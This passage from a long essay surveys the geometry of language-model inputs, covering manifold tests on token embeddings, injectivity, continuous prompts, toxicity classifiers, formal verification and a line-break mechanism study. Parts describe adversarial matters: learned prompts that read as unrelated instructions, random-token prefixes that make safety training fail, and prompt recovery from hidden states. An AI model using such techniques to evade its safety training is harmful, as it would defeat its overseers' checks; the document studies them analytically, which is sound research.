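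Similarity of meaning seems the most relevant measure, but it depends on the purpose. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" are close for a search engine, because both are about the bridge's safety, but they are opposites for someone about to cross it. Persistent homology needs only a list of distances, so it would run on any such measure, but the holes it found would depend on the analyst's choice.

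### Filling the gaps with embedding vectors

The usual remedy is to ignore the vocabulary and treat the embeddings as the input. The Jacobians of language models in the earlier sections also rely on this. With 4,096 numbers per token, the 1,000-token text is again a point in a space of about 4.1 million dimensions, and the model has an output and a Jacobian at every point in it.

This approach assumes that the points between tokens matter, although no text produces them. Suppose a model has three tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The functions x and x − sin(2πx) give the same output for all three tokens, but their slopes at 1 are 1 and about −5.3. Two models can therefore respond identically to every prompt and have derivatives of opposite sign. The derivative is a real property of each network, but the network's responses to text don't determine it.

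The results also depend on the choice of metric. A programmer could divide the first number in every stored embedding by ten and add a step that multiplies it by ten again. The model would respond to every prompt as before, but the distances between embeddings would change, and a token's nearest neighbour could change too. The pullback metric avoids this problem because it measures how far the output moves when the embedding changes. However, it gives lengths along paths through points that are not token embeddings, and the analyst still has to choose a metric for the output.

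Some systems feed a model vectors that match no token. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) lets a model reason with "latent tokens", which are weighted sums of token embeddings. If the weights can be any numbers, these sums can produce almost any vector, since 128,000 embeddings normally span all 4,096 dimensions of the embedding space.

### Testing whether the tokens lie on a smooth surface

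Geometric arguments about language models often assume that the token embeddings lie on a manifold inside the larger space. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) develops a statistical test of this assumption, which counts the tokens within a distance r of a chosen token as r increases. The count grows as rᵈ on a d-dimensional surface, so a graph of its logarithm against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. The slope is about 53 for the token "#" in GPT2, so a 10% larger radius contains roughly 156 times as many tokens.

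The test's *null hypothesis*, an assumption it can reject but never confirm, is that the token lies on a manifold whose reach is at least some chosen value. If so, the slope should stay the same below that distance, so the test rejects the hypothesis if it finds a statistically significant change in slope there.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a more general assumption, that the tokens lie on a *smooth fiber bundle*. They define this as a manifold, possibly with edges, that maps smoothly onto a lower-dimensional manifold, where the rank of the map's Jacobian equals the lower dimension everywhere. A long strip of paper 0.2 units wide is an example, because each point maps to its position along the strip. Around a point in the middle, doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 quadruples the area inside it, but doubling it from 1 to 2 only about doubles the area, so the slope falls from 2 to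 1 as the radius grows. The slope can never rise in a fiber bundle, so they reject this hypothesis too if they find a significant rise.

The team tested every token of four open models and rejected a hypothesis when the p-value was below 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. The fourth column below shows how many rejections to expect by chance at that threshold, without correcting for the number of tests.

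| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Expected by chance | Smallest p-value | Fiber bundle rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 19 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 |

The tests rejected the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, which is close to the rate expected by chance without a correction for multiple testing. Robinson and colleagues state that the smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If they corrected all the p-values this way, chance would produce almost no rejections, and the counts would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Otherwise, many of the rejections could be due to chance.

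The smallest p-values are harder to attribute to chance. An uncorrected p-value as low as 3 × 10⁻⁸ should turn up by chance in only about one in 660 sets of 50,257 tests. Llemma7B also has 15 tokens with p-values below 0.0001, where chance would give about three. But this evidence depends on the p-values being accurate. The counts at successive radii include many of the same tokens, so their errors are correlated, and a test that ignored this would give p-values that are too small.

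Robinson and colleagues also point out that the estimated dimension varies widely from token to token, whereas a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. For GPT2 at small radii, the median estimate is 389, with a quarter of the estimates at 20 or below and a quarter at 531 or above. Some of this variation is probably measurement error, because such high dimensions are very hard to measure with so few tokens. In 389 dimensions, increasing the radius by less than 3% would take the number of tokens within it from one to the whole vocabulary.

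The test also can't rule out every manifold, because we can draw a smooth curve through any finite set of points, including the 50,257 tokens. It can only rule out a manifold with a large reach, which doesn't bend sharply or nearly touch itself. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this, and they set the reach by inspecting graphs for a random sample of tokens. With photographs, a researcher could take more pictures to see whether a sharp bend is real, but GPT2 has no more tokens to collect.

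Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) takes the findings of Robinson and colleagues into account and assumes only that small groups of tokens with related meanings lie near a manifold. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) reports that the embeddings of a game-playing transformer form a *stratified space*, which joins pieces of different dimensions, like a sheet with a wire attached. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that all the token embeddings lie on one smooth, connected manifold with far fewer dimensions than the embedding space.

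*Chaos in reason* (2026) provides some support for a low dimension. For a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, it estimates a dimension well below that of random vectors in the same space. But this is a single estimate for the whole vocabulary, so the dimension could still vary from one part to another, as it does in a sheet with a wire attached, which would also have a low dimension on average.

### What irregular tokens might do to a prompt

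Robinson and colleagues predict that irregular tokens, those for which the hypothesis is rejected, make a model less stable. They expect responses to a prompt containing an irregular token to vary more than responses to a prompt with the same meaning but no irregular token. This might help explain why small changes in wording sometimes have large effects.

They support the prediction with a theorem about a model with a context window of w tokens, embeddings of ℓ numbers, and tokens that lie on some manifold of dimension d. If we collect m output tokens, where

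$$\frac{2wd}{\ell}<m\le w,$$

then for almost all transformers the outputs contain a faithful copy of the space of token sequences, including its irregular points. For Mistral7B, w and ℓ are both 4,096 and the median dimension at small radii is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. GPT2 would need 1,038, more than its window of 1,024. With the lower dimensions measured at larger radii, all four models meet the condition.

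Robinson and colleagues also argue that more context can't permanently remove the irregularities. They claim that if the space of single tokens is not a manifold, then adding one more token to a sequence space that is a manifold always produces one that isn't. Their proof relies on a lemma that if the product of two spaces is a manifold and one of them is a manifold, the other must be too. The lemma is false in general, because R. H. Bing constructed a space that isn't a manifold but whose product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. It does hold for simple defects such as pinch points, where two pieces of a surface meet at a single point, and Robinson and colleagues believe they see some of these in Mistral7B.

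Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't give the size of any effect on the responses. The model's function is smooth everywhere, including at an irregular token, so a sharp point in the set of tokens doesn't by itself make the output erratic. Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on response variability to future work.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb. Many ordinary English words have several meanings, so a few examples are weak evidence. Llemma7B and Mistral7B have identical vocabularies, but their lists of irregular tokens have no readable token in common. Robinson and colleagues attribute this difference to training, but we would also expect it if most of the rejections were due to chance.

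### Half a word and a mixture of two fruits

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) tested how six models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, respond to points between tokens. Their responses usually made sense even without retraining, which suggests that these points have meaning as inputs.

Their first set of experiments gives each token a *duration*, which is normally 1. Attention assigns token k a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score, s_k. Marro and colleagues multiply this by the token's duration, d_k, so the weight becomes

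$$\frac{d_k\,e^{s_k}}{\sum_j d_j\,e^{s_j}}.$$

They also moved the tokens' positions closer together to match. They then asked how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence consisting of the word "apple" four times. As they shortened the four words' duration, Llama 3's answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. In 200 tasks of this kind, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration had no effect. The ratio ranged from 1.85 for Mistral to 3.6 for Llama 2. Shortening whole sentences, such as the steps of a tutorial, had a similar effect on how many steps the models counted.

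Marro and colleagues conclude that these results are incompatible with a discrete interpretation of language models, but the formula makes the results less surprising. If the four apples and six other tokens all have equal scores, the apples get 40% of the attention. Halving the apples' durations reduces their share to 2/8, or 25%, which is what two full-length apples among eight tokens would get. It also shrinks the four positions to the length of two. The altered input closely resembles an ordinary prompt with two apples, so someone who thinks of language as discrete could also expect the answer 2.

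The other experiments test the gaps between embeddings more directly. Marro and colleagues replaced a word with a mixture of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas" and gradually changed the proportions. The answer to whether the mixture was red moved smoothly from yes to no, but Llama 3's answer to whether it was a fruit was yes for every mixture. For some mixtures, several models gave the most common colour as green, which is typical of neither red apples nor yellow bananas.

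The model is a smooth function, so its answers would change smoothly whether or not it understood the inputs. It is more informative that the model counted every mixture as a fruit, because a smooth function could easily have output "no" halfway between two points where it outputs "yes". Marro and colleagues interpret the answer "green" as knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas. A simpler explanation is that both apples and unripe bananas can be green.

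They also measured how sharply the answers changed for 50 pairs of related things and found some variation between models. They acknowledge that the models never saw most of these in-between inputs in training. The experiments cover straight lines between words with a lot in common, so they don't show that a model responds sensibly to a mixture of "bananas" and "therefore", or to a random vector far from every token.

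### Whether different prompts ever give the same hidden state

A *hidden state* is the vector that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. A function is *injective* if it never gives two different inputs the same output. If different prompts always gave different hidden states, the distance between those states could serve as a distance between prompts. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost always do.

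In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve in a plane. They construct one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different last hidden states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly chosen parameters therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. The number of pairs of prompts is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Training by gradient descent preserves this, because a step can stretch and fold a region of parameters but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

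In a test with 100,000 texts, which make about 5 billion pairs, no two texts gave the same last hidden state. Every possible next token was then added to each of the ten texts whose hidden states were closest together. For Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, this made about 343 billion pairs, again without a match. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no exact matches in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to 8 bits.

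The theorem assumes exact arithmetic. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has about 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, prompts longer than about 3,860 tokens outnumber these values, so some of them must share a hidden state, though there is no reason to think anyone will come across such a pair.

Injectivity doesn't establish that the hidden states give a useful distance. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the smallest distance between any two of the 100,000 texts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last, so distances depend on the layer. The theorem also doesn't imply that texts with similar meanings are close together.

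The theorem also doesn't extend to the points between tokens, because a continuous function can't map 4.1 million dimensions into 4,096 without giving some different points the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly describes language models as invertible for token inputs but not for arbitrary vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues recommend viewing language models as functions of token sequences rather than of points in the embedding space.

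However, one of their experiments supports the continuous view. They built a program that reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, using the gradient with respect to the embedding to choose which tokens to try next. On 50 prompts of ten tokens each, it recovered every token of Mistral's and Llama 3.1's inputs after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average, compared with about half if it tried tokens in random order. The slope between tokens must therefore contain information about which real token produced a hidden state. The program already has the preceding tokens at each step, though, which makes the search easier. It also recovered every prompt on GPT-2, where an older method that uses gradients recovered none.

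### Learned prompts that match no text

Developers sometimes adapt a model to a task by learning a *continuous prompt*. They place a few vectors in front of the user's text and adjust them by gradient descent until the model does the task well, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. These vectors don't have to match any tokens, so in practice the model receives inputs that lie between tokens.

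Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that interpreting a continuous prompt by finding the token nearest to each of its vectors can be very misleading. They trained continuous prompts for GPT2 on five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In addition to the usual training objective, they penalised the distance between the learned vectors and the embeddings of an unrelated text. The 62 texts they used were instructions for other tasks or random sentences.

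On one set of film reviews, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 92.4% to 91.9% and gave the nearest tokens an overlap score of 98% with the unrelated text. Across the five tasks, the overlap was generally at least 94% and the relative loss of accuracy was under 2%, except on a task about types of question, where the overlap was 86% and the loss was 2.3%. A prompt that made the model classify reviews could therefore read as an instruction to do something else.

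This need not conflict with the fruit experiments, where points near a word had a related meaning. Marro and colleagues followed straight lines between two words, whereas Khashabi and colleagues searched for vectors with a particular effect. A 14-token prompt for the version of GPT2 they used has 17,920 numbers to adjust, so there are many directions to search. Adversarial attacks on images succeed for the same reason.

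The team also used a weak definition of "nearest", choosing the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with the vector. If two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (100, 99) counts as the first token, although it is far from both and points almost exactly between them. The penalty on distance limits this problem but doesn't remove it. GPT2 was also not trained to follow instructions, so the unrelated texts may have had little influence on it anyway. A model that follows instructions might be harder to mislead in this way, but among the models Khashabi and colleagues tested, the mismatch was worse in the larger ones.

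### Images and audio

Many current models also accept images or sound. A common design uses a second network to turn an image into a series of vectors, which take the place of token embeddings. A slightly altered image is still an image someone could send, so derivatives with respect to the pixels describe possible changes to the input.

Digital images are a finite set too. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of MNIST's size. But grey levels are ordered, and level 101 looks almost the same as level 100, whereas tokens 100 and 101 may have nothing in common. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend their zero-dimension result from text to images.

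When a prompt contains both a picture and a question, the input space has a separate copy of the image space for every possible question. An analyst can measure distances and slopes within a copy, but no continuous path connects one copy to another. Some models convert pictures or sound into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which makes these inputs discrete, the same problem that text has. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to models of images and music.

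### What would settle the dispute

A direct experiment would test whether the geometry between tokens predicts what happens when one real token replaces another. If J is the Jacobian with respect to one token's embedding e, then replacing that token with one whose embedding is e′ should change the output by about

$$J\,(e'-e).$$

A researcher could calculate this prediction for thousands of replacements in many prompts, run the model on the altered prompts and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. The prediction may fail because the step from one token to another may be too long. If it predicted actual changes much better than the plain distance between e and e′, measurements in the embedding space would be informative about real text. If it did no better, those measurements would mainly describe inputs that users never send.

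The claims about irregular tokens need two checks. The first is to run Robinson and colleagues' test on artificial sets of about 50,000 points from a known smooth surface and count how often it wrongly rejects. The second is to write pairs of prompts with the same meaning, where only one contains an irregular token, and measure how much the responses vary. The tokens in each pair should be equally common in ordinary text, because models may handle rare tokens badly for reasons unrelated to geometry. The fruit experiments could also include unrelated words and random directions as controls.

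Which points should count as inputs depends on who controls the model, so no experiment can decide it. A chat user can send only tokens, so a failure at a point between tokens can't affect them. A developer who trains continuous prompts, or an attacker who has the model's parameters, can use any vector in the space.

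## Whether geometric measurements answer questions about particular behaviours

A website that screens messages for toxicity receives only real text, so its owners can ignore the points between tokens. In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) used geometric measurements from inside a language model to determine whether a given message is toxic. This is the best evidence against the view that researchers should start from a behaviour, because the measurements were not designed for any particular one.

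### Detecting toxic text from gate boundaries

Each layer of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, contains thousands of *gates*. A gate computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a token's vector and applies the Swish function to it, and the layer multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The first sum changes sign across a flat boundary. The 7-billion-parameter version has 11,008 gates per layer and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the boundaries in one layer can divide the space of vectors into about 10³¹⁵⁰ pieces.

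Balestriero and colleagues treat the layer as affine on each piece, in a softened sense. But even with ReLU gates, the layer would be quadratic on each piece, because it multiplies two sums that both depend on the input. Their measurements don't depend on the layer being affine, since they use only the signs of the gates' sums and the distances to the boundaries.

For every token, the method records the share of gates that are on and the distance to the nearest boundary. It then summarises the whole text with seven numbers per layer: the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the shares, and the mean, minimum and standard deviation of the distances. Suppose a layer had only the three boundaries of the seven-region example network, and a text had two tokens, at (1, 2) and (3, −1). The first token has two of the three gates on and is 1 unit from the nearest boundary. The second has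 one gate on and is 0.71 units away. The mean share is ½ and the mean distance is 0.85.

The 32 layers of the smaller Llama 2 give 224 numbers per text. The team trained simple classifiers on these numbers, using texts labelled toxic or non-toxic. Some of the toxic texts came from Jigsaw, a collection of Wikipedia comments that people had rated for toxicity. For the rest, the team took 20,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and inserted a toxic sentence at a random position in each. The non-toxic texts included the same 20,000 samples without the added sentence.

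The values below are *AUCs*. An AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random non-toxic one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six ready-made toxicity classifiers | 65.2% to 82.1% |
| First three layers of Llama 2, random forest | 94.7% |
| All layers of Mistral 7B, linear classifier | 98.5% |
| All layers of Llama 2, linear classifier | 99.2% |
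| All layers of Llama 2, linear classifier, with harmless Wikipedia comments added | 89.8% |

The last row, from the paper's appendix, changes how we should read the others. The main text lists harmless Wikipedia comments among the non-toxic examples, but the appendix indicates that the headline tests left them out. A classifier could then get many answers right by recognising Wikipedia comments, without detecting toxicity. The features are well suited to this, since a linear classifier in another experiment used them to distinguish harmless Jigsaw comments from six other sources of text with an AUC of 99.3%.

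The inserted sentences raise a similar problem. A random sentence in the middle of a patent or computer program is out of place even if it is polite, so the classifier may have detected the interruption rather than the toxicity. Inserting harmless sentences into the non-toxic samples would test this.

The comparison also favours the new method because the team trained its classifiers on texts from the same collection as the test, whereas the six others were ready-made. Classifiers like those six usually read at most 512 tokens, so they may have missed toxic sentences late in long documents. A more informative baseline would be a linear classifier trained on the same texts with the model's ordinary activations, which would show whether the boundaries add anything.

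On the official Jigsaw test, the features scored 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the best entry in the original contest. This surprisingly high result needs an independent check. The team found insults in the training data that raters had marked as harmless, and if the test labels contain similar mistakes, a near-perfect score means reproducing them. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 99.86%, so the method runs at that scale, though the larger model brought no improvement.

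These features are computed by running the model on one text at a time, so they describe only the tested texts and leave out any piece that none of those texts reaches. The pieces also divide the space of vectors inside a layer, not the model's input space. The method uses information about toxicity only after the geometric measurements are complete, when the classifier learns from human labels what "toxic" means.

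Another experiment in the paper tested the behaviour of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. Balestriero and colleagues took 280 toxic prompts and put ten random tokens in front of each, five times over. For every version, they counted the tokens that received more than a tenth of the largest attention weight, which they use as an estimate of intrinsic dimension. A second language model judged the replies and found toxic text more often as this count rose. The count may help predict when the safety training fails, but it doesn't identify what in the model failed.

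### Proving a property without listing regions

*Formal verification* starts from a property and a set of inputs, and either proves that every input in the set has the property or finds one that doesn't. For example, suppose we want to prove that the classifier from the earlier sections assigns every point with both coordinates between 0.1 and 0.8 to class B. The classifier assigns an input to class A if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2 is positive and to class B otherwise.

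The simplest method bounds each neuron separately. Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are each at most 0.8, so the expression is at most 0.4, which proves nothing. The bound is loose because the method doesn't use the fact that h₃ is largest when x₁ and x₂ are smallest.

A better method keeps the connection by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines that bound it. Neuron 3's sum, z = 1 − x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.6 and 0.8, and on that range max(0, z) is at most (4/7)(z + 0.6). Substituting this gives

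$$h_1+h_2+h_3-2\ \le\ \tfrac{3}{7}(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac{4}{7}(1.6)-2\ \le\ -0.4,$$

because x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.6. The bound is negative, so every point in the square belongs to class B.

If the bound were still too loose, the program would *branch*, treating the cases with neuron 3 on and off separately. The expression is at most −0.4 when the neuron is off and exactly −1 when it is on. The program stops dividing a case as soon as a bound is tight enough to decide it, so one bound can cover a huge number of regions. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

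An annual competition measures what these programs can do in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 pixel values |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that checks the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
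| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 |

The winning program, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108, and its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A deliberately simple program that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without branching solved 1,551, so nearly half of the problems were fairly easy.

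Other problems remain hard even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One contributor gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about six such image classifiers. It ran out of time on 2,994 of them, including 14% of the problems for one network. The proofs also depend on the software being correct, and the judges recorded 94 answers from one leading program that were either wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

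Size is a greater obstacle for language models. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times as large as VGG16, the largest network in the previous year's competition. The transformers in the competition are far smaller, with two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers also replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify.

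The sentence classifiers come closest to a behaviour such as refusal. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other screens medical questions. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and converted them all to embeddings. The program must then prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing those embeddings.

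A successful proof covers infinitely many points in the box, but most of them match no sentence, and the embedding of a new rephrasing could fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and not the much larger language model that computed the embedding.

### Shorter proofs from understanding a mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for whole models in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest number in a short list. Lists of four numbers from a vocabulary of 64 give 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it is the longest kind of proof.

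The models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this mechanism to cover many lists at once. For each combination of largest number, last number and competing smaller number, it checks whether the largest number gets enough attention in the worst case. This takes on the order of 64³ (about 260,000) checks. The result is weaker because the proof counts every list in a group as a failure if the worst case fails.

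The team tried 102 proof strategies and compared their lengths with the accuracies they guaranteed. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave stronger guarantees for the same length. This trade-off can be used to test an explanation, because a wrong account of how the model works won't support a short proof with a strong guarantee.

The main difficulty is the parts of the model that the explanation leaves out. If there are 100 small leftover terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01 with a random sign, they typically add up to no more than about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances grow as errors pass from one layer to the next. A large language model has many layers and far more unexplained structure, so it is unclear whether the approach can work there. The approach also needs a precise definition of the right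 answer, which is easy to give when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but hard when it is refusing a request well.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

For some behaviours, a probability is more useful than a proof. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a model produces one chosen token when its inputs come from a stated distribution. Plain sampling is impractical if the output is rare enough, as the confidence bounds in the section on slices imply.

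*Importance sampling* estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs that are likely to produce it and correcting for the bias. Suppose a model gives a certain output only if three particular tokens appear in the first three positions, each with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000. The output then has a probability of 10⁻⁹. If we instead draw each required token with probability 1/2, one sample in eight produces the output on average. We weight each success by its original probability divided by the probability with which we drew it, which gives (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. One eighth of that is 10⁻⁹, which matches the true probability, and a few hundred samples are enough for a good estimate.

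In a real model, researchers don't know which tokens to favour. One of Wu and Hilton's methods chooses them using the gradient of the output's score with respect to the token embeddings. This local geometric measurement therefore helps to answer a question about real text, even though the gradient describes steps to points that match no token.

Their other approach extrapolates from ordinary samples without searching for the rare output. One version splits the model's final vector into two parts, assumes they are independent, and combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how close the two parts are to being independent.

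Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions. They used about 4.3 billion samples per distribution to establish that the outputs had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. With a limit of 65,536 samples, both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Importance sampling can fail without warning if the search overlooks a group of inputs. In the example above, a second, equally likely combination of three tokens might also trigger the output. If our sampling didn't favour it, we would almost certainly never see it, and our estimate would be half the true value. The method also requires a formal input distribution. In the experiments each token was independent of the others, but tokens in real users' requests are not, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of future requests.

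### Finding texts that share an activation

*InverseScope* (Luo, Zhou and Dong, 2025) studies what information an activation inside a language model contains by training a generator to write texts that produce nearby activations. For example, if the activation came from a complaint about a late train, and the generated texts were all complaints but mentioned buses, parcels and meals, the activation would seem to encode that the text is a complaint, but not that it is about a train.

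This method explores the input space without using the points between tokens, because every sample is real text. It also doesn't assume that each concept corresponds to a direction. Luo and colleagues report that it works on open models with up to 14 billion parameters and reveals analogies between whole sentences. In the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, they attribute its efficiency to a new way of feeding the target activation into the generator. *InverseScope* uses dedicated control layers, whereas earlier designs put extra tokens in front of the text.

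Which texts match an activation depends on how close a match has to be. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost never share exactly the same hidden state, so at a distance of zero the only match would usually be the original text. At a large distance, almost any text would match. The generator may also favour certain kinds of text, so a theme the texts share could come from the generator rather than the activation. Even a perfect set of texts would show only what information the activation contains. Researchers would still have to change the activation and see whether the response changes to learn whether the model uses that information when it refuses a request.

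### The curve behind a line break

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, made that kind of change while studying a much simpler behaviour in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. Suppose lines are 50 characters wide, the current one has 43, and the next word is "bridges". The word and the space before it take eight characters, but only seven remain, so the model should predict a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well although it receives tokens and not individual characters.

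The team found that the model represents the running character count as a position on a curve. The curve winds through about six dimensions of the model's activations, with neighbouring counts next to each other. A straight line would need only one dimension, but nearby counts would be hard to tell apart. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them perfectly but take about 150 dimensions.

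The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. In a simplified version, the model stores a count c as the point (cos θc, sin θc) on a circle, where θ is a fixed angle per character. It stores the line width w in the same way. If an attention head rotates the count by a further angle θs and takes the dot product with the width, the result is

$$\cos\big(\theta\,(w-c-s)\big),$$

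which is largest when exactly s characters remain. Several heads with different values of s together show how much room is left. The model then represents the remaining room and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. Deciding whether the word fits means checking which side of a straight boundary the resulting point lies on.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the part of the activation that held the count with the version for a different count, and the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly. They also used the account to find inputs that cause wrong predictions. Certain character sequences, such as @@, which has a special role in some computer files, draw attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the count.

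This is a geometric explanation of a behaviour in a commercial model, and the team chose the task before looking for the geometry. To plot the curve, they averaged the activations for each character count, so they had to know already that character counts matter. A general survey of the same activations would mix texts with different topics, languages and styles, and a curve that occupies only six of thousands of dimensions would be hard to notice.

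Line breaks are an unusually favourable case, however. The correct answer depends on three easily calculated numbers, so the researchers knew which quantities to look for. A model's decision to refuse a request, by contrast, may depend on the topic, the user's apparent purpose and the earlier conversation, and nobody knows how to put those on a numerical scale.

### What each method could establish about a refusal

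The methods answer different kinds of question, and the strongest guarantees come from the smaller models.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from gate boundaries | Whether a text resembles labelled examples | Why the model responds as it does | 70 billion parameters |
| Formal verification | That no input in a stated set breaks a rule | Behaviours that nobody can write as a formula | 138 million parameters |
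| Compact proofs | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | Strong guarantees when much of the model is unexplained | One-layer transformers |
| Rare-output estimation | The probability of an output under a stated distribution | Triggers that the search overlooks | Four-layer transformers |
| Text generation from activations | Which texts produce a similar activation | Whether the model uses the information | 14 billion parameters |
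| The line-breaking study | The internal steps behind one behaviour | Other behaviours | Claude 3.5 Haiku, of undisclosed size |

Suppose a model refuses a question about household chemicals but answers a similar one. The gate features could show that the refused question resembles texts people labelled dangerous. Generated texts could show that its activation also fits requests about poisons. An intervention like the one on character counts could test whether the part of the activation that fits those requests causes the refusal. None of this would guarantee that the model refuses every dangerous question, and methods that give guarantees have so far worked only on much smaller networks with precisely defined tasks.

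The four-step argument against mapping the whole input space holds up well here, since none of the six methods lists the regions of its network. Linear bounds, gradients and a curve of character counts were still useful once the researchers had a specific question. The gate features are a partial exception, because the same 224 numbers served both to detect toxicity and to identify the source of a text. That comparison leaves untested whether the gate features contain anything that ordinary activations lack. A simple experiment would be to train one classifier on the gate features and another on ordinary activations, using the same requests, to predict which ones the model will refuse, and then to test both on topics that neither has seen.
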